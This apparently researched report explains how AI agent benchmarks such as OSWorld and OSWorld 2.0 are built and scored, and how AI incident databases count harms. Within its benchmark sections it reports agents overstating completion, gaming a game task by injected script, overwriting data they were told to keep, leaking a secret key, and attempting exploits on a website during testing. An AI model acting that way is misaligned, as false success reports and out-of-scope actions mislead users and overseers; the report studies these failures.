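# Measuring AI agents' task performance and counting AI incidents

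## Two numbers and the terms needed to read them

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, observing the results as it goes. Researchers measure agents by giving them a fixed set of tasks and publishing the share they complete. Other groups collect accounts, mostly from the news, of events in which AI did harm, and publish how many they found in each year.

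The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes figures on both agent performance and AI incidents. The best agents' accuracy on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near harms from AI systems in the real world, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The two figures appear in separate chapters, one on technical performance and one on responsible AI, but a reader could easily combine them and conclude that agents got about five times better while the damage grew by more than half. Lynch (2026) describes the theme of the whole report similarly in *Inside the AI Index*, the institute's April 2026 summary, saying that capabilities are advancing quickly and that the ability to measure and manage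 them is advancing more slowly.

The two figures cover different periods. The incident totals compare two calendar years. The 12% matches the best result that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OSWorld* when they introduced the test in April 2024, and the 66.3% belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model. The incident totals also change after publication because the database keeps adding entries for past years, as Stanford HAI warns in a footnote. The OSWorld figure can also appear as a different percentage. College students who tried the same tasks completed about 72% of them, and one of the AI Index's charts rescales every score so that this human result equals 100%, which turns 66.3% into roughly 92%.

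### One task, from instruction to verdict

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, went through OSWorld's tasks one by one and gives a very simple office task as an example. The agent receives a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with a slide presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint. The instruction reads, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

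A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot click on anything by itself. The harness is the software around the model that shows it the computer's state, passes on its actions and sets its limits. Here the harness sends the model the instruction, a general description of the setup and a view of the machine, which may be a screenshot, a text listing of the windows and buttons on the screen, or both. The model replies with a line or two of Python code, for example to click at a point 300 pixels across and 540 down, or to press the control key and C together. The virtual computer runs the code, and the harness sends the model a new view.

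The loop then repeats. For the slides, a sensible run might select the last two thumbnails, choose the duplicate command, check the result and save the file. The run ends when the model outputs a special action or reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15. The special actions are DONE, if the task seems finished, and FAIL, if it seems impossible.

A model can attempt a task only through a harness, so a score measures the two together. In Xie and colleagues' results, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, completed 11.36% of the tasks when it worked from the text listing and 5.03% when it worked from screenshots alone. A table that lists only the model's name would not show this difference.

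After the run, a program or model called the checker decides whether the result counts as a success. OSWorld's checkers are short programs. One function fetches the relevant part of the machine's final state, such as the file the agent modified, and another function tests it. For the slide task, the checker would open the saved presentation and look for the two extra slides in the right place.

The score depends only on the final state. Epoch AI points out that an agent is not penalized for reaching the target by an unusual route, so it may use the menu, copy and paste, or skip the slide program and edit the file with a script. By the same logic, an agent that damaged another document would still pass if the checker never opened that document.

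A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The success rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent completes in full. OSWorld has 369 tasks, of which most testers run 361, since eight need a Google account and cause technical trouble. As an illustration, 66.3% of 361 is about 239 tasks, against about 45 of the full 369 for the best agent of April 2024. (The fit is not exact, because Xie and colleagues' scoring rule allows a fraction of a point for a goal partly achieved.)

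Some benchmarks also publish a partial score, the average share of a task's checkpoints that an agent satisfies, whether or not it finishes the task. For OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, Epoch AI tracks both the partial score and the share of tasks completed in full, and charts the latter. The choice matters to anyone who wants finished work, because an agent that duplicates only one of two slides has satisfied half of the request, but the user still has to open the file and fix it.

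### Incident, hazard and report

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, spent more than 18 months of expert discussion on what to call an AI incident. The definition in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* covers any event, or series of events, where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

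- injury or other damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event or condition in which an AI system could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so. The OECD applies both definitions in its news-based monitor, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Users can view incidents, hazards or both.

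The AI Incident Database uses looser wording. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an event in which an AI system is "implicated" and which allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. An event can therefore count even if no harm occurred, the AI was not the sole cause, or the claim is unproven. Atherton and McGregor state that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on every factual claim in them.

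The AI Incident Database's yearly total includes near misses as well as harm, so it is not a count of injuries or injured parties. In one batch of 100 entries that the database classified by outcome, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear.

The looser wording still excludes some reports. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), three of the people behind the database, described its definition as "eventy", meaning that something has to occur. Their example was a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" said to press charges with 97% accuracy. The story was alarming, but it did not qualify because it described no harm that had taken place. It is not entirely clear how this fits with counting near harm, but presumably a near miss counts as an event, unlike a worrying product announcement. The same story might well count as a hazard under the OECD's scheme.

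A report is one article or document about an incident, and an incident may have many reports. Widely covered incidents have dozens and obscure ones have only one, so a count of reports measures press attention as much as anything else. The figures of 233 and 362 are counts of incidents, which avoids that problem but still requires deciding what makes one incident.

Three entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in November 2026 show how widely incidents vary. A driverless bus in Toyooka, Japan, struck a roadside stone wall on the first day of a passenger trial, and nobody was hurt. A romance-scam ring in Taiwan allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million. AI agents that a safety-testing company was evaluating attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website, and the write-up of that case describes three separate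 events. Each entry counts as one incident, so a reader can learn almost nothing from the total about how much harm took place.

### Where the two practices came from

Benchmarks come from two older practices. Software engineers test a program by running it on prepared inputs and comparing the output with the expected result. Machine-learning researchers test a system on a fixed set of examples with known answers and report the share it gets right. The classic example is ImageNet, a test of naming the objects in photographs, whose results in the AI Index go back to 2012. Early tests of computer use followed the second practice closely. They stored demonstrations of a task and scored an agent against the demonstrated steps. Xie and colleagues objected that this marks down an agent that finds another correct way to do the task. Inspecting the machine afterward, as in the slide task, returns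 to the engineers' method.

The practice of keeping incident records comes from industries where failures kill people or cost a lot of money. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* credits much of commercial aviation's growing safety to a shared archive of past accidents and incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) traces the database's inspiration to the CVE program, computer security's public catalog of known software flaws.

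The word "incident" changed meaning when AI reporting borrowed it from aviation. In aviation, an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident is an event that substantially raised the risk of an accident, such as a small cockpit fire that goes out quickly. The OECD uses "incident" for harm that did occur, which is closer to aviation's "accident". In the AI Incident Database, the word covers both actual harm and events that raised the risk of it. A reader who assumes the word means the same thing across fields, or even across databases, can easily be wrong about whether anyone was hurt.

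The AI Incident Database's stated aim is to learn from experience so that people can prevent or soften bad outcomes. In aviation, for example, a detailed report of one cockpit fire serves that purpose no matter how many flights landed safely that day. Working out whether flying has become more dangerous also requires the number of flights. Airlines record that number, but nobody keeps a comparable record of every use of AI.

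### A rate and a count

A success rate is a fraction, and both halves of it are known:

success rate = tasks completed ÷ tasks attempted

Doubling the number of tasks does not by itself raise or lower the rate. An incident count is a numerator without a denominator. The missing denominator is exposure, the amount of AI use during which incidents could occur, measured in units such as miles driven, users or tasks run. The numerator is also incomplete, because it depends on the capture probability, which is the chance that an incident that occurred is recorded in a given database.

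Very different circumstances could therefore produce the same totals of 233 and 362, a rise of about 55%. Assuming the database caught the same share of incidents in both years, incidents per use fell by about 22% if AI use doubled over that time, but rose by about 29% if use grew by only 20%. The total could also have risen with no change in AI use or the number of incidents, if the editors found 55% more of the incidents that occurred.

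*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which compares the two databases, partly defends raw counts. It argues that AI harms are so badly underreported that even a database that counts some events wrongly probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That is a fair argument about the level of harm in one year, but it doesn't make the trend reliable, because a lower bound can rise either when harm rises or when the count gets closer to an unchanged true total.

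Better performance doesn't have to lower the count either. In another made-up case, agents attempt 1,000 tasks at a 12% success rate and fail 880. Later they attempt 10,000 at 66.3% and fail 3,370. The failure rate has dropped by more than half, while the number of failures has nearly quadrupled. Most failed tasks harm nobody, and plenty of harm involves no failure. If the allegations in the Taiwanese case are right, the voice software did exactly what its users wanted. So neither the success rate nor the incident count can be worked out from the other.

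The success rate has a known denominator of 361 tasks, but OSWorld chose or adapted those tasks without sampling from what people ask agents to do at work. A 66.3% success rate therefore does not mean that a user's next request has a 66.3% chance of going well.

### What the evidence has to settle

The pair of figures runs together four questions that call for different evidence.

Test scores can show whether agents' ability rose only if the tasks, the checker and the harness stay comparable from year to year and the checker passes only correct results. They don't show whether agents did more useful work, because no one relies on what an agent produces in a benchmark. Measuring useful work requires evidence from people who gave agents real jobs and then used, repaired or threw away the results.

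Incident counts raise two other questions. The first is whether harm rose. Answering it requires separating changes in actual harm from changes in what reporters cover and editors record, and finding a way to weigh a scraped wall against 20,000 defrauded people. The second is whether the risk per use rose. Answering that requires dividing the count by a measure of exposure for the same kind of AI system and the same period. If use grows fast enough, total harm can rise even as each use becomes safer.

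## Tests on short computer tasks

The case that agents became better at using computers depends heavily on OSWorld, a hand-made collection of 369 tasks. According to Xie and colleagues, nine computer science students who co-wrote the paper spent more than three months and about 1,800 working hours on the tasks. The students looked for things that people had asked about or taught, in official guides, how-to sites such as WikiHow, questions on Reddit and Stack Overflow, online courses, and tip videos on YouTube and TikTok. They used view counts and votes to help decide what to keep. They took 84 of the tasks from older benchmarks.

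Many people post questions about a single program, but few describe a job that uses several, so for those jobs the students combined existing examples or made up scenarios from daily life. As a result, the tasks that most resemble office work are often the least closely based on what real users wrote. The finished set has 268 tasks that use one application and 101 that use more than one.

The applications are common and free to use: the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program, the VLC video player, the image editor GIMP, the code editor VS Code, LibreOffice's three main programs and Ubuntu's own tools. Epoch AI cites a count of the fewest steps each task needs, where a step is a click, key press or text entry. The median is six, which is what it takes to fill an image's background with green in GIMP. Only about 5% of tasks need more than 50 steps. One of the longest, grading multiple-choice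 exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

The maintainers accept scores on all 369 tasks or on the 361 that remain without the Google Drive ones.

### The starting state and the impossible tasks

Each task runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which the tester can reset to a saved copy after every attempt. A short configuration file sets up the machine for each task. In one task, the agent must update a bookkeeping sheet from recent receipts, so the file has the machine download the sheet and the receipt images to the desktop and open the sheet. People often want help halfway through a job, so Xie and colleagues prepared 302 different starting states, which took about an hour per task.

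Early agents' success depended a good deal on how the screen looked at the start of a task. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which one of their better setups succeeded about 51% of the time. They then moved the windows, shrank them or cluttered the screen with other programs, changes that would trouble a person for no more than a moment. The success rate fell to between 15% and 37%, depending on the change.

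Besides clicking and typing, the agent can drag and scroll, and it can choose to wait if a program is slow to load.

Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible. They ask for a feature that a program no longer has or never had, as real users sometimes do, and the agent earns the point only by giving the FAIL signal. This is sensible to test because an assistant that fakes a result is worse than one that admits it can't do the task. Because of these tasks, an agent that immediately gave up on every task would score 30 out of 369, or 8.1%. Xie and colleagues tried 26 combinations of model and input in 2024, and 21 of them scored less than that.

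### How the script decides

When the agent stops, OSWorld's software brings the relevant window to the front and saves the file if the task calls for it. A script then checks the result. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script looks for any amazon.com cookies still stored in the browser. For the bookkeeping task, it compares a range of cells with a correct copy the students prepared. In another task, the agent must address an email reminder to everyone who hasn't paid tuition, and the script reads the recipients from the mail program's text listing.

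Writing a checker took about two hours per task, and the set needed 134 different ones. OSWorld can cover almost any program because each checker can look wherever a particular program keeps its results. Writing so many custom checkers also leaves a lot of room for mistakes. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the students spent 400 hours double-checking the tasks before release, and outside groups still reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, released OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version, in July 2025.

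The script checks only the end state, so it doesn't distinguish clean runs from messy ones. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) broke more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether an agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this basis, against 83.4% on OSWorld itself. The gap may mean that some passing runs skipped or botched steps, or that the agent found a legitimate route that the subgoals didn't cover, which end-state checking is designed to allow. The two averages alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

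Damage outside the checked area is easier to deal with. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test on Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web in which a script inspects the saved files item by item. In the company's example, the agent has to fill in one total in a spreadsheet, and the script checks that the total is right and the other cells are unchanged.

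### Other ways to check a web task

Three well-known benchmarks for web agents made different choices, and the differences affect what their scores mean.

WebArena has 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. If the agent has to find something out, the checker compares its answer with a stored one. If the agent has to reach a certain page, the checker looks at the final URL, and if the agent has to change something, the checker inspects the page or the site's database. Xie and colleagues count only five checking functions for all 812 tasks, which come from 241 templates, so adding tasks takes little work. The copied sites stay the same from one test to the next, but they lack the real web's redesigns, pop-ups and robot checks. Comparing answers is the weakest of the checking methods, because it can reject a correct answer in unexpected words or accept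 a lucky guess.

WorkArena runs on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for support tickets, equipment orders and similar paperwork. When a task asks the agent to create or change something, the checker queries the platform's database and compares each field of the resulting record with the request. This check is very exact and doesn't depend on what the screen looked like. Because the correct record follows from the request, the designers could generate thousands of variants from a few dozen templates. But the method works only where software keeps its results in structured fields. It also can't check whether a colleague would understand a ticket's description, only that the ticket has one.

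AssistantBench gives agents questions to answer on the live web that take some searching, such as questions about local businesses or property prices, and compares the final answer with a reference answer that people prepared in advance. Its designers didn't have to copy any websites, and the agent faces the web as it is. However, the reference answer becomes outdated when a shop closes or a price changes, and a correct answer then counts as wrong. A test like this also can't include tasks that involve buying, booking or posting anything, because the agent's actions would be real. An agent may also get the answer from its training and never open the right page.

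OSWorld is mostly like the first two, because it inspects a machine that the tester controls. But about a tenth of its tasks rely on live websites, and those tasks have the same problem as AssistantBench.

### Who the humans were

The human baseline is the success rate of people given the same tasks, and on OSWorld it is 72.36%. Xie and colleagues measured it with college students majoring in computer science, who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. The researchers timed each attempt and recorded whether the result was correct. The median task took 112 seconds, but a good number took 15 minutes or longer. Epoch AI suspects that many of these longer times are due to people finding their way around unfamiliar programs such as GIMP.

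Scoring "above human" on OSWorld therefore means scoring above these students, who were using the software for the first time. An office worker who uses a spreadsheet every day would probably do better on the spreadsheet tasks. Nobody would reach 100%, because some of the instructions are ambiguous and some of the checkers had errors. Xie and colleagues don't break down why the students failed, so it is unclear how much of the 28% failure rate came from lack of skill and how much from flaws in the test.

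The human baseline for WebArena differs between sources. Stanford HAI uses 78.24%, while Xie and colleagues measured 88% when they gave 100 WebArena tasks to testers under their own conditions. An agent that scored 80% would be above the first baseline but 8 points below the second.

The human and agent scores are also hard to compare because the students took the original 2024 tasks, while agents since July 2025 have mostly taken the repaired ones. After the repair, XLANG Lab kept the old human score of 72% as its baseline and described a score of 60.76% as 84.4% of human capability. On that scale, the best scores of 2026 would be around 120% of human capability, which is hard to interpret for tasks that take about two minutes.

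### From 12% to 90%

Developers can run OSWorld themselves and publish the score, or they can ask for verification, which usually means giving the maintainers the agent's code to run. Institutions that the maintainers trust may instead submit records of their own runs, so verified scores do not always come from the maintainers' own runs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the verified results as of August 7, 2026. Steel.dev keeps a list of mostly developers' own figures, last checked in October.

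| Date | System | Score | Source of the result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with text listing | 12.24% | OSWorld's authors | original tasks, 15 steps |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.76% | verified | repaired tasks, 150 steps, may run code |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Anthropic | the figure in the AI Index |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Anthropic | 100 steps, average of several runs |
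| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Anthropic | 100 steps, average of five runs |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed's agent | 90.2% | verified | 100 steps, one run, may run code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | verified | 100 steps, one run |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Alibaba | launch announcement |

Intelligence Indeed has the highest score, 90.2%. Its system is a harness built around one or more models and can write code as well as click. The most recent result on either list is Xiaomi's own figure of 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from September 2026.

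The results from these two years come from different test conditions, because the tasks changed in July 2025 and so did the number of steps an agent may take. Xie and colleagues considered 15 steps enough for most tasks, but later agents gain a lot from having more. On the verified list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes 42.9% of tasks within 15 steps, 58.1% within 50 and 62.9% within 100. Agents presumably use the extra steps to notice and undo mistakes.

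The harness affects scores just as much. Verified results for systems with Claude Opus 4.5 as their main model range from 64.4% to 76.3%. Anthropic's own figure for Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4% after the company revised its harness. Steel.dev warns that the 83.4% for Opus 4.8, which also comes from the revised harness, is not directly comparable with older entries. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 (85.0%) is close to the verified result (86.0%), but its figure for Sonnet 4.6 from the revised harness (78.5%) is well above the verified one (72.1%).

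Looser conditions can't explain the whole rise. GBOX Agent, a system verified in November 2025, reached 64.2% under the original limit of 15 steps, about five times the best result that Xie and colleagues reported under the same limit in April 2024. Comparing their 12.24% with Fable 5's 86.0% also understates the change in one respect. The 12.24% came from a model that read the text listing, while Fable 5 worked from screenshots, with no listing and no code tools. The best screenshot-only result that Xie and colleagues reported was 5.80%. Repairs to the tasks must account for some of the gain, but they can't account for a jump of that size.

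The date when agents passed the students' score of 72.36% is harder to determine. OSAgent's developer reported a score of 76.26% in October 2025. The first verified score above the students' came that December, when Simular's Agent S3 reached 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. Single models without code tools first achieved verified scores above the students' in April 2026.

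### How much of a gap is luck

Even with the harness and the step limit held fixed, a score on 361 tasks carries some chance in it, because a different 361 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For a success rate p on n tasks it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For example, with p = 0.663 and n = 361, the standard error is 0.0249, or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points, either way, so the interval around the AI Index's 66.3% runs from roughly 61% to 71%. At 90.2% the interval is narrower, about 3 points either way. Halving the width of either interval would take four times as many tasks.

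The human baseline also has an interval of about 4.6 points either way. The 6-point gap that Stanford HAI reports between Claude Opus 4.5 and the students could therefore be due to chance, assuming the two scores are independent.

Gaps between leading models are usually smaller still. Qwen3.8-Max's lead of 0.1 points over Fable 5's verified score is less than half a task. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. This 4.7-point gap is within the uncertainty for the difference between two such scores, which is almost 6 points either way, and each company ran the test itself.

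This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because the agents take the same tasks. Easy tasks that both pass and broken tasks that both fail don't help show which agent is better, so only the tasks that one passes and the other fails matter. The verified scores of Fable 5 and Opus 5 differ by 2.6 points, or about nine tasks. If Fable 5 passed 15 tasks that Opus 5 failed, and Opus 5 passed 6 that Fable 5 failed, the difference would be just about statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If the split were 35 to 26, it would not be. Anyone can count these tasks using the recorded runs that the maintainers publish for the verified scores, but not from a leaderboard that shows only averages.

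The calculation is too generous in other ways. The formula assumes the tasks were drawn at random from a larger pool, but the students picked them for popularity and variety. It also leaves out the variation between runs of the same agent on the same task, and nearly all the verified scores come from a single run. The top entry on a long list has also probably had some luck, since luck helps an entry reach the top.

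The long-term trend is still clear, because a rise from 12% to 86% is many times larger than any of these intervals. But the ordering of the top five or ten systems is unreliable.

### What a near-perfect score supports

OSWorld is close to saturation, the point at which top scores are so high that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between systems. According to Epoch AI, saturating OSWorld would show only that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular open-source applications, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. The model can do some of these tasks by writing code instead of using the mouse.

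This is a real ability that agents mostly lacked two years earlier, but it is narrower than "using a computer". XLANG Lab writes that the original team largely avoided tasks that take a long time, need deep professional knowledge of a program, involve understanding video or depend on fast reactions. Leaving these out made the benchmark practical to build, but it means a high score is not evidence of how well agents do such tasks. The same maintainers released OSWorld 2.0, with much longer tasks, in June 2026.

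Skill in LibreOffice now appears to carry over well to the software most offices use. In Artificial Analysis' test, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in Microsoft's web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line accounted for most of the points the leading models lost, and the order of the top four depended on them. The company tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to do so that separated the best models on browser use.

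A passing score is weak evidence that an agent understood what it was doing. In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) showed leading models three shuffled screenshots from one desktop recording and asked for the correct order. The best model scored 65.1%, compared with about 17% for guessing. A saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by one character in the title bar. An agent that misses this difference can still pass if the checker saves the file during its own cleanup.

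The remaining failures are also easy for a user to miss. Artificial Analysis found that the models lost points mostly by misreading values on the screen. Of 400 attempts that the agents finished but that lost points, 349 ended with a message that reported the work as done and mentioned no limitations.

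## Tests on work that takes hours

By mid-2026 the best agents completed more than 80% of OSWorld's tasks, but a typical task takes a person only about two minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores overstate progress, because the tasks rarely involve more than one or two applications and mostly reward self-contained actions. In a longer job, a late step often depends on something the worker read an hour earlier. XLANG Lab therefore released a second benchmark in June 2026, with 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

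The 1.6-hour figure is a rough estimate. Two annotators each gave a time range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints. Yuan and colleagues also report an average length of 318 steps, compared with about 30 for the original OSWorld, but the 318 figure comes from one agent, Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 190 steps on the same tasks, and 103 when it could send several actions in one step.

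### Making the tasks

A small group of annotators trained by the lab produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from YouTube tutorials and official documentation, tried out the software, and drafted tasks from Reddit discussions, online guides and their own work. The lab also interviewed practitioners, which gave good ideas but took too much effort to do on a large scale. Questionnaires yielded few usable tasks, and proposals from a language model tended to string unrelated operations together.

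The tasks are mostly outsiders' reconstructions of professional work, although many of the input files, such as receipts and tickets, are real or adapted from real ones. The set also favors work familiar to people in a university lab. Research, education and creative production make up more than 40% of the set, which includes a conference expense claim and a student visa form.

Many tasks need websites, and the lab built 31 of its own so that the contents stay fixed and the checker can read the final state. MailHub stands in for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and VaultBank for an online bank. The invented names keep an agent from going to the real Gmail during a task.

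In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In one of them, the agent has to fill in a purchase-order form, and partway through, a manager raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor in chat messages. An agent that reads the rules only at the start will fill in the form incorrectly.

Six tasks require the agent to notice a problem and ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a fixed set of facts, plays the user and answers the agent's questions. In the visa task, for example, the financial certificate on file shows $12,000 but the program costs $18,000, so the agent should stop and request a new certificate.

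Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, which the checker applies to the final state in no particular order. Programs do most of the checking. A language model judges things like whether an email suits its context, and its judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. In a trial on 20 tasks, the judging model agreed with human graders on 98.5% of checkpoints.

Quality control had three stages. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring rules, two people did each task from start to finish, and several leading agents then attempted it while the researchers looked for loopholes and unfair failures. In one loophole they describe, the task asks for the shortest walking route but the checker verifies only the waypoints, so a driving route would pass.

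Some problems with the tests got through. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the shortfall in the visa task, obtained a corrected certificate and submitted the application, but lost points because of a fault in the checker. In a review of four models' runs, a mismatch between the scoring and the visible or intended result was a plausible factor in 31% to 43% of runs, depending on the model. This category also includes expired sessions and resets, but the finding suggests that the tests caused some of the failures.

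### One expense claim from start to verdict

The task in the paper's first figure is to claim expenses for a trip to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 and a talk at Stanford. The user says that the receipts should be in the inbox, that the bank account can confirm the charges, and that an earlier report has the user's personal details. The agent starts with the reimbursement guide open in LibreOffice Writer and browser tabs open for the email, the bank and the expense system, ExpenseFlow.

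By step 9 of the run that Yuan and colleagues trace, the agent has found which account code goes with each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then works through the emails. It has to pick out the total of $2,353.99 from the receipt for four nights in Menlo Park, which first lists a nightly rate, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38.

At step 139 the agent opens an old expense report to find the employee number and cost center, which appear nowhere else. At step 249 it filters the bank transactions by travel and finds two flights and two stays to match with the receipts. At step 274 it runs a Python script that puts screenshots of the evidence into three documents. It starts the form's first page at step 290 and submits the claim at step 492, with five expense lines and the three documents attached. A new email also changes the claim, and the task contains an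 inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

The checker scored this run 0.76. The agent had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. The task counts as a failure in the success rate, and the user would have to find the two mistakes among hundreds of correct details.

### The first results

Checkpoints carry different weights, as Epoch AI notes, so the score for one task is

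task score = weight of checkpoints passed ÷ weight of all checkpoints

The partial score averages this number over all tasks. The leaderboards call the success rate binary accuracy or completion.

Yuan and colleagues tested seven models with up to 500 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a success rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% and 49.5%, and no open-weight model completed more than 5% of the tasks.

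Opus 4.8's typical unfinished task was less than half done, not a near miss like the expense claim. If 20.6% of the tasks scored 1 and the average across all tasks was 0.548, the unfinished tasks must have averaged (0.548 − 0.206) ÷ (1 − 0.206), or about 0.43.

GPT-5.5's success rate was 13% whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps, according to the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. GPT-5.5 used only about 95 steps on average, so it must usually have ended its attempt before reaching the limit. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate, with one action per step, increased from 4.6% to 13.9% as the limit went from 150 to 500 steps.

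Opus 4.8's attempts cost about $72 per task. Dividing by the success rate gives roughly $350 per finished task, compared with about $200 for GPT-5.5. Neither figure includes the time someone would need to check which tasks were finished.

Success rates fell as tasks got longer. On tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 completed 24% and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. On the 17 tasks that take people 163 minutes or longer, neither of them completed any, nor did the two weaker models in the comparison. With only 17 tasks, a model with a true success rate as high as 16% could still complete none. Length can't be the only difficulty, because scores were also low on the shortest tasks.

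### Where the runs went wrong

The agents could mostly click, type and write code well enough, but Yuan and colleagues found that they were bad at keeping track of the whole task. They dropped constraints, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it.

In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Opus 4.7 preserved the row but missed a late approval for one of the purchases. In another task, an agent had to use FreeCAD, a design program, to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. The result looked plausible but had the wrong geometry and scored 0.35.

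The agents also rarely went back over their work. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them took up less than 7% of their activity. Reviewers marked about 80% of the runs by both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 as ending too early or declaring success too soon.

One failure happens because the screen changes faster than the agent can respond, not because the agent forgets something or is careless. On a hotel-booking site, a promotional pop-up keeps moving. A person closes it without thinking, but by the time an agent has studied a screenshot and clicked on the close button, the button is somewhere else.

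The examples are more convincing than the percentages because each model attempted each task only once, and GPT-5.5, one of the models under review, labeled the behaviors, though people verified its labels.

The score also leaves out some of what agents did during the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game by adding a script to the page that read the screen and pressed the keys, so its success is weak evidence of an ability to react to a moving image. Another agent published a project with a secret access key still in it. A third downloaded 372 MB of audio with about 398 MB of disk space left. The benchmark has eight safety checks for such side effects but reports them separately from the score.

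### Scores since June

Within months, developers published much higher scores.

| System | Success rate | Partial score | Source of the result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues | June version |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic | August version, modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI | August version, offline subset |
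| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google | August version, offline subset, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta | August version |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI | version not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI | version not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI | version not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 70.6% | Anthropic | average of five runs |
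| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 70.2% | OpenAI's launch table | August version, offline subset |

OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, confirms the 72.6% and gives a time of roughly 40 minutes per task. The figures for Fable 5.1 come from Steel.dev, which attributes them to Anthropic's system card. A footnote on OpenAI's page also says the card used modified tasks and grading. In early December 2026, Snorkel AI ranked Opus 5 first and had no entry for the newer Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

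Several things make the rows hard to compare. XLANG Lab changed both tasks and grading between its June and August versions, and Yuan and colleagues advise comparing results only within one version. OpenAI and Google used a subset of tasks that work without internet access, which could make a model's score higher or lower than on the full set. Some developers report the average of several runs, while others report the best run.

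The step limit also affects scores, and it affects some agents more than others. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Opus 4.7's partial score is 20.3% with 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. Yutori's own model, Navigator n2, scores 45.5%, 62.0% and 65.2% at the same limits. Part of the difference is that Navigator n2 could send several actions in one step and Opus 4.7 could not, so the same step limit doesn't allow every agent the same amount of work.

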